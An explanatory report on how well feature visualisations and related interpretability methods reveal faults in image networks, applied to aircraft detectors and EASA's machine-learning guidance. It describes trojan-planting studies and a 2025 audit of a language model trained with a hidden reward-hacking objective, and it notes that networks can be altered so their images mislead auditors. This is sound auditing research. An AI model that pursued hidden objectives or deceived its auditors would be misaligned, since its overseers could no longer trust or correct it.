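To measure how often generated images reveal a fault, researchers plant one in a network and ask people who do not know about it to identify it from the images.

### Forks labelled as cicadas

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper, Li and colleagues planted 12 trojans in a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. A trojan is a fault that makes the network predict a wrong class when a particular trigger appears. Four triggers were small pictures pasted into a photograph, such as a smiley face that made the network predict "bullfrog". Four were styles applied to the whole photograph, such as the texture of elephant skin, which produced "ice cream". The last four were everyday objects, such as a fork, which produced "cicada".

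The everyday-object triggers are the most like a fault in an aircraft dataset, because the researchers planted them by changing labels, without altering the photographs. They relabelled about one training image in 1,500 for each object. The resulting associations were weaker than the others, with the object triggers working on 31 to 43 per cent of validation images, compared with 82 to 100 per cent for the pasted pictures and styles.

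The researchers tested seven existing methods for generating revealing images and two new ones. Each method produced 100 images per fault, and the researchers kept the ten with the best optimisation result rather than choosing by eye. A group of 100 people saw each method's images and picked the trigger from eight options. Another 100 people saw the images from all nine methods together.

Guessing would give 12.5 per cent correct answers, and the best method reached 49 per cent. Some of those answers must have been lucky. If a fraction $r$ of people recognised the trigger and the rest guessed, then

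$$r + \frac{1-r}{8} = 0.49$$

which gives $r = 0.42$. Suppose a developer's own procedure had the same detection rate and never raised a false alarm. A clean result would then lower the probability of a fault from 20 per cent to about 13 per cent.

Results varied widely between methods. Images made by adjusting their component waves to maximise the class score, as Olah and colleagues do, gave no convincing sign of success. Images generated by a small auxiliary network to maximise the same score were among the most helpful, so the first method's failure cannot mean that the class score contains no trace of the fault. Images for individual neurons in the last hidden layer helped less than images for the class score, and Casper and colleagues suspect that they often showed features unrelated to the trigger.

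Two of the other successful methods generate a patch that makes the network predict the chosen class when inserted into other photographs. This resembles the earlier suggestion for the traffic cone of letting the optimiser change only a small part of the image.

No method helped people to recognise the styles. This suggests that the methods might also fail to reveal faults like the one in Minsky's version of the tank story, since slightly darker prints are more like a style than an object. Combining the images from all nine methods gave the best average result, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

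Heatmap methods did worse on an easier task, which was to mark the position of a trigger already pasted into a photograph. Most of the 16 methods tested struggled to do this better than a simple edge detector.

A real fault is probably harder to find than these trojans. Casper and colleagues point out that networks tend to learn trojans strongly, and their participants chose from eight options that included the right answer. Someone who picks "fork" from a list after seeing a blurry image of one might never have thought of forks without the list. But a developer can spend days on one detector and look at far more than ten images.

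### Four secret triggers

The same network contained four more object triggers that the researchers kept secret. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition that challenged entrants to identify them. Entrants knew which four classes to examine. This time they had no list of options, and they could use any method.

| Entry | Lawn mower | Drum | Coho salmon | Punching bag |
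|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct trigger | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| SNAFUE | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |
| Prototype Generation | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree |
| FEUD | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant |
| TextCAVs | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| RFLA-Gen2 | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |

In some of the wrong answers, the entrant may have found ordinary features of the class instead of the planted one, since boxing gloves often accompany punching bags and a barrel looks like a drum. Tagade and Rumbelow, who entered Prototype Generation, noticed that maximising the class score in their own method tended to hide the trojans behind stronger features that the network had learned from normal photographs, as in the earlier example where the logo sits on a lower peak than the rotor. The tendency remained after they changed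 the target quantity, and they doubt that the method is practical for finding trojans at scale.

The two entries that identified all four triggers both compared the trojaned network with a clean one. TextCAVs, which generates no images, estimates how sensitive a class score is to each concept on a long list of words, then looks for concepts that affect the trojaned network but not an ordinary ImageNet network. RFLA-Gen2 generates patches and uses differences between the predictions of trojaned and clean networks.

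These results are hard to transfer to an aircraft developer, who has no network known to be free of the fault. A detector trained on another company's photographs might be a partial substitute. If those photographs included empty helipads, the difference between the two detectors could point to the marking. But if both companies bought their pictures from the same agency, the comparison would not reveal the fault.

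RFLA-Gen2 also had the best result so far on the 12 original faults. Across the two studies, several methods helped people find the pasted pictures and the everyday objects, but people still could not find the styles.

In *Auditing Visualizations*, Denain and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether visualisations of abnormally trained networks look different from those of normal ones. The visualisations differed when the abnormality was stark, but subtle abnormalities were harder to detect. The methods also often failed to identify the inputs that caused the abnormal behaviour, such as images with a spurious cue. A missing group of photographs seems more likely to cause a subtle abnormality than a stark one.

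None of these experiments used an aircraft detector, but planting faults in detectors is feasible. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026), a paper on a European Space Agency competition, reports that the US standards institute NIST included object detectors in a series of trojan challenges. An aircraft developer could plant a few faults in copies of the detector, for example by adding a logo to every helicopter in the training images, and measure how many the readers find.

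### A language model with a hidden objective

The same kind of test exists for language models. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to produce whatever reward models score highly, even when the high score is a mistake. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three discovered it, using sparse autoencoders, tests of the model's behaviour and searches through its training data. The fourth team, which could prompt the model but had no access to its internals or training data, failed.

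Access to the internal features and the data clearly helped, but the three successful teams had both, so the game does not show how much each contributed. A follow-up examined eight techniques separately, though the people running it already knew the answer.

Searching the data may also have been easier than it would be for images. The researchers had taught the model about the errors of reward models before training it to exploit them, so its training data contained text about those errors, and someone with a rough suspicion could search for the right words. A dataset of aircraft photos, by contrast, contains no text saying that the photographers left out empty helipads.

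### Predicting which photograph activates a unit

Planted faults test the whole procedure, but only on a few cases. Prediction experiments test a single step on many units. People study a unit's images, then judge which of two new photographs activates it more strongly.

In the first experiment of *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ten people did this for an Inception V1 network, an ImageNet classifier from 2014. They were right 82 per cent of the time after seeing generated images and 92 per cent after seeing photographs. Without any images to study, they were close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They were also more confident with photographs and answered almost four seconds faster.

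A second experiment with 23 people compared ways of presenting the images. With a single strongly activating image, people answered correctly 65 per cent of the time when it was generated and 73 per cent when it was a photograph. With nine images that activated the unit most and nine that activated it least, they were correct 72 per cent of the time for generated images and 91 per cent for photographs. People who had worked with such networks did no better than laypeople, and units that experts had picked as easy to interpret were not significantly easier than random ones.

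Photographs arguably have an unfair advantage because the test also uses photographs. The researchers reasonably reply that the purpose is to explain how a network handles natural images. But the test gives generated images no credit for their main theoretical advantage, which is separating what a unit responds to from what merely appears alongside it. Suppose a unit responds to a logo that appears on every helicopter in the dataset. Someone who wrongly believes that the unit responds to rotors will still choose the right photograph every time, and will score the same as someone who learned about the logo from a generated image.

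In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested for that advantage. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two versions, each partly covered by a 90 × 90 pixel square. In one, the square was placed where it reduced the activation most, and in the other, where it reduced it least. Participants had to pick the version that activated the unit more strongly. If generated images show what causes a response, people who have studied them should know which part of the photograph matters.

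The researchers recruited 323 people online and divided them into groups that saw different images:

| Images studied beforehand | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Generated images | 68% |
| Photographs, blurred photographs, or a mixture of generated images and photographs | 66–67% |

Generated images helped a little compared with no images, but had no significant advantage over photographs. The two lead researchers also took the test and performed about as well as the other participants. These results are direct evidence against the claim that people learn more about causes from generated images than from photographs, at least for this network and this method of generating images. However, the test is fairly coarse, because a square of that size can cover a rotor and a logo at once, and then knowing which one matters does not help.

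### Newer networks and less extreme photographs

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) later tested whether newer networks are easier to understand. They collected more than 130,000 answers about 767 units in nine networks, and 76,000 of those answers passed their quality checks. People who had photographs to study were right about 80 per cent of the time for every network. None of the newer networks scored better than GoogLeNet, also called Inception V1, and the most modern designs scored slightly worse.

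Generated images were less helpful than photographs for all nine models. They were noticeably more helpful for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial changes than for an ordinary one, which supports Neuhaus and colleagues' choice to use such a model in their search for shortcuts. But photographs were still far more helpful, even for the adversarially trained model.

The most worrying result came when Zimmermann and colleagues changed the task slightly for two networks. The two photographs to choose between had previously come from the very top and bottom of the unit's range. Now they came from slightly less extreme positions, starting with the 99th percentile at the upper end. Accuracy fell sharply for people who had studied photographs, and almost to chance for those who had studied generated images. The activations had a single smooth peak, so there was no sign that the less extreme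 photographs belonged to a separate kind of response.

This matters for an aircraft detector because false alarms may not produce extreme scores. In the earlier example, an empty helipad gets a helicopter confidence of 0.62, while a helicopter on a helipad gets 0.96. A developer who understands only the images that score near 0.96 may not be able to predict how the detector behaves on those that score near 0.62.

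*Beyond Top Activations* (2025) identifies a related flaw in the usual way of checking descriptions of units. Raters who see just the most activating inputs can judge only recall, the share of activating inputs that the description covers. For example, if a unit responds only to R66 helicopters, the description "helicopters" fits every top image, even though most helicopters do not activate the unit. The paper therefore recommends measuring how well a description matches activations across all inputs.

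A control experiment suggests that the accuracy figures are also somewhat inflated. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated the photograph test for two of the nine networks but replaced the most activating photographs with ones from the middle of the ranking. These photographs give almost no information about the unit, so people should have been right half the time. They were right 60.0 per cent of the time for the ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for the vision transformer. They could still see the least activating photographs and rule out an answer that resembled them.

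The original scores were 83 per cent for the ResNet-50 and 80 per cent for the transformer. Relative to the new baselines, the transformer does better, so small differences between networks in this test mean little. The advantage of photographs over generated images is better supported. It also appeared when people saw one strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, so ruling out answers cannot fully explain it.

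Colin and colleagues then designed a test in which participants either clicked where they expected a feature in a new photograph or described the feature in words, instead of choosing between two options. The features were found with a sparse autoencoder. For each one, participants saw an image generated with MACO, nine highly activating photographs and heatmaps for those photographs. The researchers analysed 13,400 answers from 377 people. In the table, a clicking score of 50 is chance level, and agreement measures how similarly different people described a feature.

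| Network | Clicking score | Agreement | Confidence, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, trained with labels | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S, trained with labels | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

People were most confident about DINOv2's features, although they were worst at locating them and agreed least about what the features were. The runway-landing network in the study by Valentin and colleagues started from a smaller version of DINOv2. Further training on runways may have made its features clearer, but an assessor should not rely on a picture of an atom just because it seems easy to understand.

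The networks' scores did not correlate with their performance on other tasks, so the gap between networks does not seem to reflect a trade-off with performance. People better understood features that were active in a small area of the image. DINOv3, whose training promotes such local features, scored much higher than DINOv2 on the clicking task. Participants saw all three kinds of material together, so the experiment could not isolate the contribution of the generated images.

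### Do generated images take the same route through the network?

The finding in *Don't trust your eyes* that ordinary networks process generated images and photographs differently comes from a check on the class scores of Inception V1. For each layer, let $\rho_{\text{gen}}$ be the average rank correlation between the activations for a generated image of, say, a cat and those for photographs of cats, $\rho_{\text{same}}$ the correlation between photographs of the same class, and $\rho_{\text{diff}}$ the correlation between photographs of different classes. The result is

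$$s = \frac{\rho_{\text{gen}} - \rho_{\text{diff}}}{\rho_{\text{same}} - \rho_{\text{diff}}}$$

A value of 1 means that the network processes the generated cat as it would a photograph of a cat. A value of 0 means that the generated cat's activations are no more like those for cats than the activations for a photograph of a pizza are. The value stayed close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third.

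Generated images have unusual colours and textures, so some difference in the early layers is expected. The paper accepts this but argues that activations in the middle layers, which respond to parts of objects, should be more alike. I find this a convincing reason for doubt, but the check covers all activations in a layer, and a developer may care about only one feature. A helipad marking could have the same effect in a generated image and a photograph even if most other activations differ.

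Tagade and Rumbelow designed Prototype Generation partly to address this problem. They use weak regularisers and adjust the pixels directly, so that the regulariser affects the images less and the network processes them more like natural images. Their entry identified three of the four secret triggers, so its images clearly contained information that also applied to photographs. However, the competition report does not measure how closely the network's processing of those images matched its processing of natural ones.

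In a more recent success, *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applies the method to a model that predicts brain activity. For a brain region known to respond to faces, different runs consistently produced face-like images. The clearest face did not come from the run with the highest activation, so the paper recommends choosing examples by eye from several runs. Choosing by eye works when the researcher already knows to expect a face, but in a data audit it would bring back the confirmation bias that fixed rules are meant to prevent.

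### What the highest score leaves open

*Don't trust your eyes* also proves limits that no better optimiser can remove. A simple example shows the idea. Suppose a score depends on a rotor and a logo, each with a strength between 0 and 1, and two networks weight them differently:

| Image (rotor, logo) | Network A: 0.9 × rotor + 0.1 × logo | Network B: 0.1 × rotor + 0.9 × logo |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
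| (0, 0) | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Both networks have the same highest-scoring and lowest-scoring images, with the same scores. These facts are not enough to tell whether a logo alone will score 0.1 or 0.9.

The theorem extends this to much broader classes of functions, including neural networks in general. Take any rule for predicting a unit's activations from its highest and lowest points. For every unit $f$ there is another unit $f'$ with the same two points, for which the rule's prediction $\hat f$ is badly wrong somewhere:

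$$\max_x\,\lvert f'(x) - \hat f(x)\rvert \ \ge\ \tfrac{1}{2}\,(f_{\max} - f_{\min})$$

Always guessing the midpoint between the highest and lowest activation never does worse than this. Nothing can guarantee a correct answer even to the easier question of whether a new image's activation will be closer to the maximum or the minimum. Guarantees exist only under strong assumptions, such as that the function is linear with a single input, or that it changes very slowly.

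The theorem covers the worst case, and the misleading unit $f'$ may be one that no ordinary training run would produce. Developers also use regularisers and see several peaks, which gives them more information than the theorem allows for. For example, with the penalty $0.5\lVert x\rVert^2$ from the earlier linear example, the two networks in the table would produce different images, $(0.9, 0.1)$ and $(0.1, 0.9)$, although a real detector's score is not linear.

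As the paper acknowledges, the theorem does not show that generated images are useless. The paper recommends them for exploring a network but not for confirming a claim about it, and advises combining them with dataset examples and other methods, as Olah and his co-workers also do. The two sides therefore disagree less about practice than the paper's title suggests. The recommendation supports using generated images to look for an unexpected logo, but not treating the logo's absence as evidence that the data are sound, which is a problem for Cima and colleagues' hypothesis test.

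### Untrained networks and shuffled labels

Another kind of check destroys what a network has learned and looks at whether the explanation changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, did this for heatmaps in two ways:

1. They replaced a trained network's parameters with random ones, starting at the last layer and working back to the first, and compared the heatmaps before and after.
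2. They shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. They then compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

If a heatmap stays the same in the first test, it cannot depend on the parameters, and if it stays the same in the second, it cannot show what the network learned about the relationship between images and labels. The heatmaps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, hardly changed when the researchers randomised the parameters, and both methods failed the checks. Their heatmaps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which involves no training. Simple gradients and GradCAM passed the checks.

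For some other methods, the heatmaps still looked right after the parameters had been randomized, so someone judging by eye would have missed the change. The outline of a bird remained visible, although the rank correlation with the original heatmap, calculated with signs kept, had fallen to about zero.

The outline survived because these methods multiply the gradient by the photograph or do something similar. This explanation does not apply to an image generated from noise, since no photograph is involved. But a learned prior could cause the same kind of problem, so a developer who uses a strong one should also run the procedure on an untrained network.

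The second test is especially useful for checking training data. A developer could shuffle the "helicopter" and "no aircraft" labels, train another detector on them and generate images from it with the same settings. If its helicopter images also contained an H, the H could not be evidence that the original labels had linked helipads with helicopters. This requires one additional training run, or several if the developer wants to know how much the images vary by chance.

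*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) criticises these checks, showing that the results of the random-parameter test depend on the images used. It combines two objects in one image, such as a digit and a shape, and trains one network to recognise the digit and another the shape. A correct heatmap should highlight a different object for each network. Guided Backpropagation passes this modified check, so the paper argues that such tests alone are not grounds for rejecting it.

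A developer should therefore run the checks on images like the ones the system will process. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both of the original tests to detectors, which makes the tests easier to adapt.

### Checking a network that someone else trained

All the experiments so far assume that nobody is trying to deceive the reader. This matters for independent verification because a network can be altered so that its generated images mislead. *Don't trust your eyes* concludes that a third party who did not train the network, such as a regulator, cannot rely on these images for an audit, and adds that dataset examples can be manipulated too.

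The risk may be small for an established aviation company, but an independent check should not depend on the developer's honesty. Suppose the developer submits a detector with 60 generated images, all showing ordinary rotors. The assessor could repeat the procedure to confirm that the developer reported the images truthfully, but would still have to trust the network that produced them. Watching the training, or repeating it from the declared data, would reduce that dependence but take considerable resources.

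The assessor can also use any suspicious image as a lead and test it on photographs that the developer has never seen.

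## What aviation regulators ask for

EASA's current guidance on machine learning mentions both maximally activating inputs and generated inputs, but only as examples of methods a developer could use. The guidance is not law, and the specifications that would turn it into rules were still a proposal in September 2026.

EASA published this guidance, Issue 02 of its Concept Paper, in March 2024. It covers systems that assist a person (Level 1) and systems that decide or act automatically under a person's oversight (Level 2). Its numbered objectives state what the applicant (the company seeking approval) should do. Many come with "anticipated means of compliance", which describe the evidence EASA expects to accept.

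### Verifying the data

Under objective DM-07, the applicant verifies the data throughout preparation. EASA suggests checking completeness by dividing the operational design domain into boxes, one for each combination of parameter ranges, and counting the images in each. The number of boxes grows very quickly with the number of parameters. Ten parameters with five ranges each give 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million boxes, so a dataset of 100,000 images would leave about 99 per cent of them empty even if no two images shared a box.

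An applicant can check whether data is representative by using standard statistical tests to compare the distribution of a parameter with the expected one. EASA gives image brightness as an example. A brightness test could catch the darker prints in Minsky's version of the tank story if the developer compared the pictures with tanks to those without. But EASA warns that such parameters may be too shallow for images, because nobody can list every possible background. It also tells applicants to set requirements for choosing and verifying a technique before they use it, to avoid confirmation bias. The same rule would suit generated images equally well.

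Some of these suggestions come from MLEAP, an EU Horizon Europe research project on approving machine learning. Applicants rarely have reliable information about how often things occur in the operational domain. EASA concludes from MLEAP's results that applicants have to assess completeness case by case, with several methods and usually a great deal of expert work. One method is to plot the dataset in two or three dimensions and look for clusters and empty spaces. Another is to measure how similar the samples in two datasets are, such as the training and test sets.

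Neither method would necessarily reveal that a dataset lacks pictures of empty helipads. In a two-dimensional plot, those pictures might belong in a region that other airfield pictures already fill. The training and test sets would also look alike, because the same photographers took the pictures in both.

Under DM-08, the applicant confirms at the end that the operational design domain and the datasets were appropriate, as part of the independent data and learning verification in the W-shaped process. This includes checking that the developers identified the input space correctly, reassessing the domain and confirming that the test set covers all of it. DM-08 therefore requires the applicant to check the link between data and learning assurance. Evidence that the operational space was wrongly identified would matter more for this objective than for any other.

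A related objective, LM-16, includes a check that the performance evaluation covered all pairs of operating parameters. This is far more achievable than covering every combination of all the parameters. Ten parameters form 45 pairs, and if each parameter has five ranges, each pair has 25 combinations, for a total of 1,125. If the list included "helipad marking visible" and "helicopter present", the empty helipad would be one of four combinations for that pair, and the developer could hardly overlook its absence from the evaluation. The check works only for parameters on the list, but a generated image showing an H could prompt someone to add the marking.

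### The objective that names the methods

EASA separates explanations for pilots and other users from explanations for engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators. For the second group, the applicant identifies who needs explanations (EXP-01) and what they need them for (EXP-02). These needs should at least include strengthening the link between input and output, detecting residual bias in the network and helping to show the absence of unintended behaviour.

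Under EXP-03, the applicant then identifies and documents methods that meet these needs "at AI/ML item and/or output level". For the item level, which concerns the network as a whole, EASA refers to CoDANN II and lists filter visualisations, generative methods and maximally activating inputs. For the output level, which concerns a single result, it lists local approximations, activation visualisations and heatmaps. EASA calls these lists illustrative and expects them to change as research and standards progress.

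EXP-03 gives these methods only limited support. Because of the "and/or", an applicant could meet it with heatmaps alone, without generating any images. It also sets no standard for the result, such as how many images to generate or how often readers should find a planted fault. The only evidence EASA cites for the methods is CoDANN II, which it wrote with a company that was developing such systems.

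In the Concept Paper's section on data and learning verification, EASA notes that EXP-02 and EXP-03 also reinforce confidence that the system has no unintended function. An applicant who uses generated images for DM-08, as Cima and colleagues propose, could cite this note.

Cima and colleagues want to use explanations to test an assumption behind learning assurance, which seems compatible with EASA's position. EASA expects explainability methods to support the learning assurance objectives, and it acknowledges that the W-shaped process may not make a complex network transparent enough. It also calls learning assurance a prerequisite for explainability, because explanations are impractical without confidence in the network's performance. The proposal need not be circular, because a developer can train and test a network first, then examine it and go back to the data if something looks wrong.

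### More critical systems, stricter objectives

How strictly an objective applies depends on the AI level and the assurance level, which for aircraft runs from A, the most critical, to D. At a given assurance level, the applicant may decide whether to satisfy the objective, should satisfy it, or should satisfy it with independence, which normally means that someone other than the developer does the verification. EASA expects the explainability objectives for engineers and authorities to be necessary at every AI level, so how strictly those objectives apply depends mainly on the assurance level.

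Criticality also affects how strictly developers must separate their datasets. EASA might accept some overlap between the test and training data for a low-criticality application, but it expects strict independence for more critical ones.

For now, EASA will accept only applications in which the machine-learning component contains nothing at level A or B. EASA says this is because there is little operational experience with the guidance and because some of the difficult objectives at these levels lack means of compliance. Engineers usually assign level A where a failure could be catastrophic and level B where it could be hazardous. CoDANN II rates an unannounced loss of traffic alerts as catastrophic without a pilot on board and hazardous with one. EASA would therefore probably not accept a traffic detector yet, unless other parts of the system made its failures less serious.

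When a company changes an approved system, objective DM-08 always applies again. EXP-03 applies again if the system moves to a new place of operation (such as another airport), takes on a new function or comes from a new development environment, but not if the same network runs on a different onboard computer. If a network starts from an existing model, as the runway-landing network did, the applicant can use explainability evidence about that model but has to add evidence about the further training.

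### From guidance to rules

EASA says it already applies its first two concept papers, including Issue 02, to certification projects through special conditions. A special condition is a requirement, binding on the applicant, that EASA sets for one product because the existing specifications do not cover a new feature.

Rulemaking task RMT.0742 aims to produce general rules. According to its terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the work builds on Issue 02 and responds to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation.

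The first result was Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which EASA published on 10 November 2025 and which contains its first proposed specifications on AI trustworthiness. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reports that the proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for data-driven systems, and that EASA wants these systems to be "both technically reliable and operationally understandable". "Operationally understandable" seems to concern pilots and controllers more than engineers, so on its own it is a weak argument for generated images.

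The consultation ran for three months, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. EASA planned a second notice for 2026 and told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that this notice would link the general framework to existing aviation regulations. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) still described the first notice as a proposal and did not mention a second.

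The same paper suggests questions that authorities could ask applicants, including how the applicant selected and labelled the data, whether the data are representative, and how the applicant verified that the network generalises. None of the questions concerns the network's internal features, so a developer who submits generated images should expect to explain which questions the images help to answer.

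EASA has also drafted Issue 03 of the Concept Paper, which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that operate with no person present. EASA (2026) asked for comments by 12 August 2026.

More detailed expectations may come from an industry standard. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019, which is writing guidelines for developing and assuring aircraft systems that use machine learning. SAE calls the document ARP6983, and EUROCAE calls it ED-324. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) opened a draft for public comment in August 2025. The committee's slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication. But EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), issued in June 2026, still lists the standard as under development. The committee's work programme, EUROCAE's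 *WG-114*, gives a target date of June 2027 for a companion report with supporting information.

The committee presented those slides at a technical exchange meeting of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). This does not show that the FAA has accepted the draft, or what it thinks of generated images. The FAA and EASA both accept DO-178C as a way to show compliance for conventional software, and a joint standard for machine learning could eventually have the same role.

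The documents differ a great deal in legal force:

| Document | Type | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 108 | Binding EU law | In force since August 2024 |
| Special condition | Binding on one applicant | In use for some projects |
| Concept Paper, Issue 02 | Guidance | Published March 2024 |
| Concept Paper, Issue 03 | Draft guidance | Comments due by August 2026 |
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposed specifications | Still a proposal in September 2026 |
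| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft industry standard | Under development in June 2026 |
| CoDANN II and MLEAP | Research | No regulatory force |

### Statistical testing, formal verification and monitoring

An applicant who wants to avoid generated images can argue that other kinds of evidence give clearer guarantees. EASA has objectives for statistical testing, formal verification and in-flight monitoring, which are all evidence of this kind.

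Under LM-04, the applicant provides a numerical bound on generalisation, and under LM-14 verifies it with the test set. EASA gives an example of a bound calculated from the training data. It limits the gap $G$ between the error on $n$ training images and the error over the whole operational space:

$$G < \sqrt{\frac{d\,\ln(2n/d) + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

The VC dimension $d$ is the largest number of inputs that networks of the chosen design can label in every possible way. The bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound on the gap is still 23 percentage points for a million training images, and 3 for 100 million. Large networks have a far higher VC dimension, and EASA concludes that such bounds are often too loose to use without an unreasonable amount of data.

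A bound calculated from the test set does not depend on the complexity of the network. By Hoeffding's inequality, 100,000 test images limit the gap between the measured and true error rates to 0.4 percentage points. This is the best argument for statistical testing, since no set of generated images can provide such a bound. Rare failures still require a lot of data. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a detector misses fewer than one aircraft in 100,000, the developer needs about 300,000 independent images of aircraft without a single miss. The bound also means little if the test set leaves out empty helipads.

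Formal verification can cover inputs that nobody has photographed. Take a photograph $x$ of bare ground and let $s$ be the detector's helicopter confidence. The applicant tries to prove that

$$s(x') < 0.5 \quad \text{for every image } x' \text{ with } \lVert x' - x\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

so no change of up to $\varepsilon$ in each pixel value can cause a false alarm. A successful proof covers an astronomical number of images, and it does not depend on anyone's reading of a picture. EASA considers formal methods promising for LM-13, the objective on robustness, but says that current methods seem limited to local evaluations. If $\varepsilon$ is 2 on a scale of 256 brightness levels, the proof covers faint noise. A white marking painted on dark tarmac might change hundreds of pixels by 150 levels each, far outside the range of the proof.

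Generated inputs have another use under LM-13. EASA wants applicants to test "adversarial" cases, which do not come from the requirements but might affect the expected behaviour. It suggests finding them with optimisation tools and adding them to the training data. A developer who sees an H in a generated image could include empty helipads in these tests. Retraining on the generated images themselves is more doubtful, given Nguyen and colleagues' results with the digit classifier.

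Under EXP-05 to EXP-07, the system monitors in flight whether its inputs are within the operational design domain, its outputs are within their performance limits and its confidence is high enough. These checks can respond to conditions that the developers never tested. But the detector may report a helicopter with high confidence on an empty helipad on a clear afternoon, even when every parameter is within its listed range. An input monitor based on the same incomplete list of parameters as the dataset has the same gap.

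Recordings from flights could help fill that gap. Under EXP-09, the applicant provides a way to record enough data to detect deviations from the expected behaviour and to reconstruct the inputs and outputs around them. EASA also expects the applicant to use this data for continuous safety assessment. If the recordings include camera frames, a developer can run the dataset search on them. These frames are a much better sample of the operational space than the original photographs, but they are available only after the system is in use.

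The argument for generated inputs is that an optimiser can start from noise and produce a feature that appears in none of the material the developers already have. The other methods start from that material, which may be a test set, a photograph or a list of parameters. The arguments against giving generated inputs much credit are that Casper and colleagues found people often failed to recognise planted faults from them, and that a dishonest developer could make them misleading.

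An authority can accommodate both points by treating positive and negative results differently. If a generated image leads the developer to consider empty helipads, the developer should add the new parameter to the operational design domain and the new photographs to the test set. The authority can then assess the resulting tests like any others. If 60 images show only rotors, the developer can record this under EXP-03 but should not do less testing because of it.

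An applicant who cannot fully meet the explainability or learning assurance objectives may still be able to proceed. Under SRM-01 and SRM-02, the applicant decides whether the remaining risk calls for additional protection, such as a monitor that disables the learned component and switches to a conventional backup. EASA does not allow such protection to make up for gaps in the safety assessment itself. A suitable backup is also difficult to provide for a camera-based traffic detector. One that relies on the positions other aircraft broadcast would miss aircraft without the broadcasting equipment, which the camera system is partly there to detect.
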